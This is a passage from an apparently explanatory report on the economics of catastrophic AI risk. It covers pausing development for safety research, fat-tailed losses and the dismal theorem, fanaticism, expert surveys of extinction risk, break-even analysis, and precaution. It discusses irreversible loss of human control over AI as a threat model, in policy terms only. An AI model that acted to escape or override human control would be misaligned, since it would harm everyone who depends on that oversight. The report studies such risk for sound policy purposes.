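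### What a slower pace would cost customers

Gan's model of risk ceilings and deadlines estimates how much service customers would lose. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and takes its probability at full speed, 75% over 18 months, from the judgment of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan also cites much lower estimates: 25% by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

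Under one rule, the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of the total for research on stronger models, instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario.

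Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the service of the first two years but only 13% of the five-year total, because service grows so quickly that most of its value comes late. If a regulator could be sure that safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, a milder rule would also leave a risk of 8%, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year total.

Gan's results complicate Bostrom's advice to pause late. In the main scenario, a year-long pause for safety research works best at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later helps noticeably only if early findings go out of date and safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Even when half of the early knowledge is lost and productivity triples, starting in the tenth month, the best time, leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%. In the main scenario, pausing in the last month or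 so raises the risk, because the developer is already running a dangerous model. In Bostrom's models, the new system poses no danger until launch. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can study a very capable system without losing control of it.

Gan reports the risk and the lost service side by side and does not convert either into money. To convert them, an analyst would need a dollar value for the service and another for keeping control of the future. The VSL cannot be used for the second value because it covers only deaths and small changes in risk.

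The conversion is easier when the risk is lower. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5%, that a catastrophe kills everyone, and that the year-long rule reduces the risk in the same proportion, to about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $470,000 to each American. Losing 13% of five years of AI service would outweigh it only if the full five years were worth more than $3.6 million to each person, or about $720,000 a year. Even if the delay also postponed the end of all ordinary deaths by a year, it would lower each person's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, while the reduced risk of catastrophe would raise it by 4.7 points.

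The rule passes easily on these figures, but only because safety research is assumed to work. If that research produced no knowledge, slowing development could increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, strict limits on research computing would then raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

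## When a tiny chance of an enormous loss decides the result

Most of the calculations so far have used a single figure for how bad a catastrophe would be. In practice, the loss could take a range of values, and larger losses are usually less likely. If the probabilities shrink much faster than the losses grow, the worst cases add almost nothing to the expected loss, and an analyst can leave them out. If the losses grow faster, a very unlikely outcome can determine the result.

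### How fat tails differ from a bell curve

People's heights roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which extreme values very quickly become rare. Earthquakes, wars and stock returns have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow. If earthquakes varied the way heights do, Japan's 2011 earthquake would have been the equivalent of a woman 20 feet tall, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*.

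*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) compares a normal distribution with a typical fat-tailed one, called a Pareto distribution. The normal distribution puts 0.13% of outcomes more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, while the Pareto distribution puts 1.5% there. The ratio between these shares becomes enormous further out. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits both distributions to the same estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C.

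| Warming of at least | Normal distribution | Pareto distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

Going from 6°C to 12°C divides the Pareto probability by about eight, and going from 12°C to 24°C would divide it by eight again. On the normal curve, going from 6°C to 12°C divides the probability by tens of millions.

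The two curves are similar in the middle, where nearly all the observations are, so ordinary experience does little to show which is right. Past records are also a poor guide when a tail is fat. Conte and Kelly point out that a new record in the 100-meter dash is usually close to the old one, whereas the next record in a fat-tailed series may be far beyond it. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) writes that he knows of no data that could settle which curve describes future warming. For AI catastrophes, there is no series of smaller cases to fit a curve to.

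### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman proved this for a simple model of climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the dismal theorem. The model has two dates, today and roughly two centuries from now.

The first assumption is about how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different levels of consumption. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion, which means that η, the Ramsey formula's measure of how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, is the same for rich and poor. If C is future consumption as a fraction of today's, an extra dollar in the future is worth C^(−η) times as much as it is now. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's. As consumption approaches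 zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit.

The other ingredient is uncertainty about the future. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose center is known but whose width is not. People must estimate the width from a limited number of observations, such as scientific studies, so there is always some chance that the true width is much larger than the data suggest. A careful forecaster averages over all the possible widths, and the result is a Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. More observations make the tails thinner, but no finite number restores the bell curve.

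The expected value of an extra dollar in the future depends on how fast the probability of very low consumption shrinks, compared with how fast the value of an extra dollar rises, as consumption falls. The table uses invented figures and an η of 2. In both distributions, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level or lower.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Chance, fat tail | Chance × value | Chance, bell curve | Chance × value |
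|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.6 | 1 in 3 billion | 0.000003 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 256,000 | 390 | about 1 in 10^35 | almost 0 |

With the bell curve, the chance of a loss times the value of an extra dollar after that loss shrinks toward zero as the loss gets larger. With the fat tail, this product grows without limit. The expected value of an extra dollar is at least as large as each of these products, so it is infinite. This holds for any positive η and any finite amount of data. A fixed discount rate doesn't change the result, because it only divides infinity by a finite number.

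Taken literally, Weitzman's theorem implies that people today should make almost any sacrifice to pass one guaranteed dollar to the future. Pindyck notes that for climate policy, this would mean giving up nearly 100% of GDP to limit warming, but he doubts that anyone would read the theorem that way. A more sensible reading, which he thinks Weitzman favors, is that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can badly underestimate the value of preventing extreme outcomes.

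Strictly, the theorem is about the value of the first dollar spent. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, discusses economists who object that it is therefore little guide to how much to spend in total. If people today could set aside a store that guaranteed their descendants 1% of current consumption, a further dollar would never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth now, so its expected value would be finite. Millner replies that nobody can make such a guarantee about the climate, since very high temperatures remain possible under a wide range of policies. He shows that total willingness to pay can then be unlimited too. A guaranteed store would help even less against extinction, because nobody would be left to use it.

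### Capping the loss

Nordhaus first responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), which argued that the theorem's conditions are limited and don't apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), uses an example to criticize the assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. Suppose that a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Under that assumption, the world should pay however small the chance of impact is, even if it is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as the VSL is finite.

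Nordhaus also looked for a fat tail in economic history, using falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, the expected loss is infinite only if η is greater than one plus a number that measures how quickly large collapses become rare. For all falls of at least 15%, that number is about 4.2, so η would have to exceed 5.2. Economists usually put η at around 2 or 3. For falls of more than 70%, however, the number is only about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. The data are reassuring about wars and commodity slumps but provide little evidence about a global collapse, because these countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

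Pindyck accepts that the distribution may have a fat tail but limits the value of an extra dollar. He argues that this value should become very large as people approach starvation but stop rising at some point, perhaps at the VSL or a multiple of it. His model compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of warming, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. With η at 2 and a dollar worth 1 when there is no warming, his formulas give the following expected values for an extra dollar.

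| The value of a dollar stops rising once consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

Any cap removes the infinity. With a cap at 90%, the thin-tailed forecast justifies slightly more spending than the fat-tailed one because it puts more weight on moderately bad outcomes. But the fat-tailed figure changes 25-fold between a cap at 90% and one at 99.9%, and it is hard to say which cap is right.

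Weitzman answers that infinity is a "side show" and that the real problem is this sensitivity of the result to obscure details about how the analyst cuts off the tail. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he adds that Nordhaus also assumes constant relative risk aversion in his own climate models. If that assumption is unreliable in extreme cases, Nordhaus's recommendation of gradual emission cuts is unreliable too.

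Millner agrees with the critics about the mathematics. He proposes a smooth formula in which even zero consumption is only finitely bad, and he shows that the results then barely change over a plausible range of settings. Outside that range they can change by a factor of about 100 million. He also cites a theorem that if losses have a cap, sufficiently small probabilities cannot affect the choice between two policies. How small they must be depends on the cap. If the worst possible loss is a billion times larger than the ordinary difference between the two policies, a one-in-a-million chance of it can still determine which policy is chosen.

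### Whether extinction is a capped loss

The loss from extinction to people alive today is capped, since each of them can die only once. For Americans, the cap is the $3.4 quadrillion from the running example. The analyst then needs only the probability of extinction and can ignore the shape of the tail. An exception would be a future worse than death, such as permanent suffering under a hostile AI.

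Even so, the height of the cap matters. Weitzman doesn't think the ordinary VSL is an adequate measure of what he calls the value of "statistical civilization". In his model, with η at 2, the share of a year's consumption that people would pay to remove a risk is

share = (risk × K) / (1 + risk × K),

where K is the value of survival in years of consumption. At a K of 1,000, a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life is worth 83% of consumption. With the $10 million VSL from the running example, K is about 180, and removing a risk of 0.1 percentage point is worth 15% of a year's consumption, or roughly $8,500. That is close to the $10,000 that simple multiplication gives. If survival of the whole species is worth ten times as much to people as their own survival, the share rises to 64%, and at a hundred times as much it is 95%. Nobody has measured which multiple is right. The delay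 in the running example passes at all of them, but a much more expensive measure might not.

On the total view, counting future people removes the cap, because the loss grows with their number. That number is uncertain, and its probability distribution may have a fat tail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 100 billion people will live after us, a 1% chance of 1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of 10 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds 10 billion to the expected number of future people. If the pattern continues forever, the expected number is infinite, even though the actual number is by far most likely to be small.

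Millner criticizes Weitzman and most of his opponents for modeling a catastrophe as a world in which everyone is still alive but consumes almost nothing, when a real one would reduce the number of people. He recommends a critical-level view, which reduces the effect of catastrophes on total welfare. But if future lives would be well above the critical level, this view doesn't cap the loss either.

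### From Pascal's mugging to fanaticism

Philosophers have studied the same problem without climate models. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom develops a thought experiment that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had named. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward that he will obtain by magic. Suppose the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the man is telling the truth. A promised reward of $1,000 trillion then has an expected value of $1,000, so someone who maximizes expected value should hand over the wallet.

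Pascal might answer that he finds larger promises harder to believe. That protects him only if his belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The mugger can multiply the reward by a million by saying a few more words, and it is not obvious why Pascal should become a million times more skeptical. Whether the mugging works therefore depends, as in the dismal theorem, on how fast probabilities fall compared with how fast values grow.

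Giving up the wallet is an example of fanaticism, in which a tiny enough chance of a large enough gain or loss outweighs any certain, moderate one. Most people find this absurd, but an argument made in small steps makes it hard to reject.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present one version in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021). A dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and she accepts. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades that each seemed sensible, she has less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years and will almost certainly die at once, which seems crazy.

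Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond, and each is unattractive:

- **Recklessness.** She can accept the whole series, and with it fanaticism. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, would then seem to outweigh every finite consideration.
- **Timidity.** She can refuse at some point. There must then be a reward so good that she would not accept even a slightly lower chance of it in return for something vastly better.
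- **Rejecting transitivity.** She can say that every ticket is better than the one before but that the last is worse than the first. She then has no consistent ranking. Someone who sold her each better ticket for a small fee, and finally sold her the first one back, could take her money and start again.

Hayden Wilkinson chooses recklessness in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing that people who reject fanaticism face even worse problems. For example, on some ways of avoiding fanaticism, whether to take a long shot today depends on things that nobody's choice affects, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt or how many people live in distant galaxies, because these determine how much value the world already contains.

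Someone could reply that such distant lives never affect her choice, and that she always prefers the safe option. Wilkinson then supposes that she is very uncertain about the distant lives, with a fat-tailed probability distribution, and constructs a case in which the long shot gives the world a better chance of reaching any given level of total value. Rejecting the long shot would be odd. Yet if she takes it, she knows that whatever she later learned about the distant lives, she would wish she had chosen the safe option.

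Wilkinson's argument is a strong reason not to dismiss fanaticism just because it sounds absurd. It is a much weaker guide to action, because it shows that a large enough reward would justify a long shot, but not that any particular long shot has a large enough reward or a probability above zero.

### What the remedies cost

Bounded utility is the philosophical version of Pindyck's cap. The value of an outcome rises with the number of good lives in it but never exceeds a ceiling. Suppose that N billion good lives have a value of N / (N + 10), so that the ceiling is 1. In Pascal's mugging, Pascal can then keep his wallet, because nothing the mugger promises is worth more than 1. But a certainty of 1,000 billion good lives has a value of 0.9901, and a 99% chance of any larger number has a value below 0.99. Someone who values outcomes this way would therefore choose the certainty over a 99%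 chance of a million times as many lives, which is the timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

The same scale also produces Wilkinson's problem with distant lives. If nobody else exists, 10 billion lives for certain are worth 0.5, and a 10% chance of 1,000 billion lives is worth only 0.1. If another galaxy already contains 1,000 billion people, the certain option adds about 0.0001 and the 10% chance adds about 0.0005, so the 10% chance becomes the better option. It seems wrong that a choice about life on Earth should depend on how many people live in other galaxies.

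A simpler remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below about one in 10,000 as zero, because healthy middle-aged people don't worry about dying within a day, which is about as likely. This rule gives us a reason to refuse the mugger, but any such threshold is arbitrary. Weitzman makes this complaint about climate models that discard the worst outcomes because their probabilities are small and imprecise.

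The result of applying a threshold also depends on how people divide up a risk. Suppose companies release 10,000 AI systems and each release has a one in two million chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator who ignores chances below one in a million would approve every release, although together they carry a risk of about 0.5%. The regulator could avoid this by adding up the risks before applying the threshold, but would then have to decide which releases to count together, and over how many years. Under this rule, there is also no reason to prevent a catastrophe whose probability is below the threshold, even if preventing it is free.

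Another approach gives more weight to bad outcomes or less weight to unlikely successes. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak allows people to do this to the extent that they dislike risk. For example, someone might square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so that a one-in-1,000 chance of a gain counts as one in a million. That makes long shots less attractive, but it doesn't end fanaticism, because the mugger can offset it by promising a thousand times as much.

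For safety measures, this approach usually has the opposite effect, because the worst outcome is the catastrophe itself. Suppose the delay in the running example lowers the chance that everyone dies from 1% to 0.9%. Someone who squares the chance of survival treats the 1% risk as 1.99% and the 0.9% risk as 1.79%, so the benefit of the delay almost doubles, from $3.4 trillion to $6.7 trillion.

The result reverses if people are averse to the risk that their own action will make no difference. The delay has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and squaring that chance to reflect this aversion cuts the benefit to $3.4 billion, far below the $1 trillion cost. But the same aversion would also discourage ordinary insurance and vaccination, which usually turn out to have been unnecessary. It focuses on whether the decision-maker will feel useful afterward, when the people at risk have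 more reason to care about how likely they are to survive.

### When the problem arises for AI

In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the dangers that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change. He thought climate change was the most worrying because its range of possible outcomes has so few limits. He was less worried about genetically modified crops, arguing that natural selection has already acted on countless mutations without producing an unstoppable plant. AI resembles climate change by this standard, since no accepted principle rules out the worst cases.

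The usual estimates of AI risk are too high for the paradoxes about tiny probabilities to apply, since a 1% chance is far larger than one in 10^21. Even the 0.1-percentage-point cut in the running example is about eight times an American's annual risk of dying in a road crash, and wearing a seat belt to reduce that risk isn't considered fanatical. The case for the delay doesn't depend on counting future people either. Someone who used bounded utility or ignored chances below one in a million could still support it.

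The probabilities become tiny when an analyst looks at one small contribution. Suppose that a team of safety researchers costs $10 million and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If each life is worth $10 million, that reduction is worth $3.4 million for Americans alive today, so the team fails the test. Now suppose that the Earth could support a billion people, each living 100 years, for another billion years. Counting those 10^16 future people makes the team's work worth $100 trillion, and it would still break even if it lowered the risk by only one in 10^16. The number of future people then decides the result, and almost any project with a conceivable link to extinction would pass.

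Acting on a small chance of making a difference is not always fanatical. One voter may have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and everyone who followed a rule of ignoring such chances would stay at home. It also isn't clear that the rule applies here. If the overall risk of extinction is 5%, that risk is too large to ignore under the rule, even though the team changes it by very little. It makes more sense to assess a whole program of research. If the benefits to people alive today justify the cost of 10,000 teams together, they also justify the cost of the average team, without counting benefits to future people.

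If the case for a measure depends on reducing risk by one in 10^16, the analyst must also be sure that the measure doesn't increase risk instead. The team's tests might reassure a developer that then releases a dangerous model sooner. An analyst who can't rule out a one-in-10^16 increase in risk has no more reason to fund the team than to stop its work. A large number of future people makes both possibilities more important, but it isn't evidence about which is more likely.

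## Deciding when nobody can estimate the probability

Deep uncertainty means there is no agreed basis for assigning probabilities. Economists also call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk with known odds. With no past AI catastrophes to count, one well-informed person can put the chance at 1 in 5 while another, looking at the same evidence, puts it at 1 in 1,000. The 0.1-percentage-point cut in the running example was an assumption, and a government considering a real delay would have no firmer estimate to use.

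### What experts estimate

The 5% median that Shulman and Thornley cite comes from a survey of AI researchers. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what a panel of AI experts predicted in May and June 2026. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the same institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI threatens humanity and 11 who feared it does. Most of the doubters were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

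Individuals have also given estimates. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists those of other well-known researchers.

| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
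|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Doubters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
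| 272 experts, late 2025 | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom", variously defined | Not stated | Under 0.01% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | "Doom", variously defined | Not stated | 99.9% |

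Much of this spread comes from differences between the questions. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Its median probability for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Either event could be called a catastrophe. In the researchers' survey, "disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the group that runs the survey, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the survey's 5% is literal extinction, which is the part a calculation based on the VSL needs.

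Small changes in wording can also change the estimates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human failure to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts also discusses an experiment in which forecasters first saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of almost a million. AI Impacts doubts that this would happen again, since people who have thought hard about AI risk don't give lower numbers than others, though they have presumably come across other rare events.

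Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's poll from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), participants in conferences on human-level AI gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 24%, while the most-cited AI authors gave it 8%. The audience of a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Selection is less of a concern in the large 2023 survey, because its invitation didn't mention risk and researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. However, only 15% of the people invited took part.

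Even a perfect survey would measure experts' beliefs, not how often AI causes catastrophes. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) reasonably warns that the public hears Hubinger's 10% as an expert measurement, though no field has a record of predicting such events. Averaging more experts' forecasts wouldn't solve the problem either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers earlier forecasts by the 2026 panel, finds that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts of AI progress comes from disagreement between them, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

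### Working backward from the cost

An analyst who can't estimate how much the delay would reduce the risk can still calculate how much it would have to. This is break-even analysis. In the running example, the required cut is

$1 trillion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) = 0.00029,

which is about 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,400. The 2003 White House guidance recommends this kind of calculation when an agency can't quantify an important benefit.

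This result shows which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose for simplicity that the estimates in the table were all chances that the next models kill everyone. If the risk is 5%, the delay breaks even by removing 0.6% of that risk. If the risk is 1%, the delay has to remove 3% of it, and at the doubters' 0.12%, about a quarter. At LeCun's figure, even eliminating the risk isn't worth $1 trillion. So someone who believes the risk is 1% and someone who believes it is 20% can both support the delay, provided they agree that it would remove at least 3% of the risk.

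None of the estimates in the table shows whether the delay would reduce the risk enough to break even. The 2026 panel comes closest. Its median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a gap of 0.92 percentage points. That is larger than the reduction of about 0.3 points at which the delay would break even if a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of Americans, but the experts were comparing scenarios, not estimating the effect of a policy. AI might progress slowly because the technology runs into limits, which would make the world safer whatever governments did. A year's delay by four companies is also a much smaller change than the difference between the panel's scenarios, in which AI is either a capable assistant or a match for the best humans.

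The delay could also backfire. Suppose it either cuts the risk by 0.1 points or raises it by 0.05 points because foreign rivals overtake the four developers. To break even, the delay would then need at least a 53% chance of cutting the risk. A 29% chance would be enough if failure left the risk unchanged.

One danger of this method is that one in 3,400 sounds easy to achieve. Few people have a feel for the difference between one in 3,400 and one in 34,000, yet the delay breaks even at the first and loses $900 billion at the second. The threshold also depends on every assumption behind the $1 trillion and $10 million figures.

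### Rules that need no single probability

Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing without a probability, or with only a range of probabilities. The invented AI system from the earlier example is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it is harmful. Waiting still reduces the 100 to 90, but now also allows safety work that limits the loss to 50. The developer could also choose never to release the system. The regret of a choice is how much less it yields than the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances.

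| Choice | If safe | If harmful | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −500 | −500 | 500 | 40 |
| Wait, then release | 90 | −50 | −50 | 50 | 76 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the choice with the best worst-case payoff, so she never releases the system. She would do the same if a safe system were worth a billion, because only worst-case payoffs count. Under minimax regret, she picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which here is waiting. This rule takes lost benefits into account, but adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. If a defense program became available that was worth 60 if AI is harmful and −100 if it is safe, waiting would have a largest regret of 110, and never releasing the system would come out best.

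In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal foundation to a less extreme rule. The decision-maker starts with all the probabilities she considers plausible. She calculates the expected value of each choice under the probability that is worst for it, then picks the choice with the highest result. If she thinks the chance of harm lies between 1% and 10%, she uses 10% and waits. If her range ends below about 2%, she releases the system now, and if it extends beyond 64%, she never releases it.

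The decision then depends on which estimates the government considers plausible. If it includes Yampolskiy's 99.9%, that figure alone determines the outcome. If it excludes everything above the doubters' 0.12%, it should release the system immediately. The experts still disagree, but now about whose estimates to include.

These pessimistic rules don't always favor caution. They support a safety measure only when people are more uncertain about the danger than about the remedy. Suppose that the risk of extinction in the running example is 1% without the delay and 0.9% with it. Strict maximin rejects the delay because everyone may die either way, and the delay also costs the country $1 trillion. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule rejects it too if the 1% is agreed but the delay might plausibly raise the risk to 1.05%.

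### Precaution and its limits

Lawmakers have often preferred a precautionary principle, under which a lack of proof of harm is no excuse for doing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a mild version of the principle, that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

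Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds mild versions of the precautionary principle sensible. Strong versions place the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk, and require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that strong versions forbid every option, including inaction, because every option creates some risk. Releasing a new AI model and delaying it both create risks, and a shorter delay carries some of each.

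Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the principle for irreversible harm, regulators who don't know how large or likely a harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, which makes option value a legal rule. The principle for catastrophic harm calls for special precautions against the worst case. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for it: people sometimes fail to grasp the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits, and some probabilities are unknown. Only the last ground involves deep uncertainty, while the other two are reasons to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly and act on it.

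The paralysis objection is weaker against a principle limited to catastrophes, because waiting a year for better chatbots is not catastrophic. The objection is stronger if delay has catastrophic risks of its own, such as a less careful rival building the dangerous system first. Sunstein himself warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI, against eliminating the worst case when that would impose high risks and costs, create uncertain new risks, or rule out large benefits or "miracles", and Bostrom's 1,400-year lives would count as a miracle.

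In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis rejects regulating AI to reduce existential risk. He argues that regulators can't tell which research is dangerous and would hold back useful work, and that regulation in one country might strengthen rogue states. He expects the benefits to be small because he considers the risk neither imminent nor probable, and he thinks a treaty would fail because nobody could verify compliance. He would subsidize safe AI instead, which he argues would also build knowledge of the dangers.

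Part of this case is weaker now. It is hard to maintain that a catastrophe is "not imminent" when the heads of leading AI companies ask for a slower pace. Verification also looks more feasible, because frontier models need huge numbers of specialized chips, and Gan cites research arguing that outsiders can detect and monitor those chips. Calling a catastrophe "not probable" was never a sufficient objection by itself, since even an improbable one can justify a delay that cuts its chance by 0.03 points. McGinnis's worry about rivals remains serious, as the 53% threshold shows, and subsidies may well be a cheaper way to reduce the risk.

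Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reply in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law and that the human right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without scientific agreement on its probability. They admit that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. If the Rio wording is the standard, the duty covers only cost-effective measures, so states must still compare costs. A state might have to require more safety research, which is fairly cheap, but not a trillion-dollar delay.

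Lawfare published a more modest reply to the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which had argued that the risk is too uncertain to guide policy. According to the reply, regulators had to act under uncertainty in other fields before AI, and critics who want them to wait for reliable numbers ignore that history.

### Whether a choice always implies a probability

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, deny that a probability can be missing. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she assigned a probability to every outcome. A government that values lives at $10 million acts as if the delay cut the risk by at least 0.03 percentage points if it pays $1 trillion for the delay, and by less if it refuses. It still has to choose if it declares the probability unknown. AI Impacts defends its surveys similarly,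 arguing that we are betting on a guess whether we rush a technology or regulate it, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever happens to decide.

The usual reply starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability for the second urn fits these choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Many people stand by their choices even after hearing this. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule accounts for their choices, because each bet on the unknown urn looks bad under some plausible mix. Bayesians answer that such people can turn down free information, which seems irrational.

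The disagreement matters little for the delay alone. Approving or rejecting it implies only that the decision-maker treats the reduction in risk as above or below the break-even point, which is not evidence about AI. The Bayesian argument is more useful for comparing decisions. On the running example's figures, a government that rejects a $10 billion safety program acts as if the program would cut the risk by less than one in 340,000. Officials who think it would achieve more than that should give another reason for rejecting it. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and minister, takes a middle position in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes expected value harder to use, but thinks that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would give up a disciplined way to take account of the scale of the loss.

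### Setting a ceiling on risk

A regulator can also cap the risk instead of balancing gains against losses. A developer above the cap has to slow down or make its models safer, whatever that costs. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan's ceiling, which a developer can stay under only if safety research is productive enough, is close to this figure.

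The regulator still has to choose the ceiling, which involves the same trade-off. At 1% a month, one company creates a risk of about 11% a year. Four companies at the ceiling create a risk of about 38% a year if their risks are independent. If the catastrophe kills everyone, each company's monthly 1% is an expected loss of $34 trillion for Americans alone, more than the country produces in a year. The delay in the running example costs about $21 billion per company per month. If stopping for a month eliminated that month's risk, it would be worth stopping at any risk above one in 160,000. By that standard, the 1% ceiling is about 1,600 times too high. Its defenders can reply that companies might be unable to meet a stricter limit before a rival catches up.

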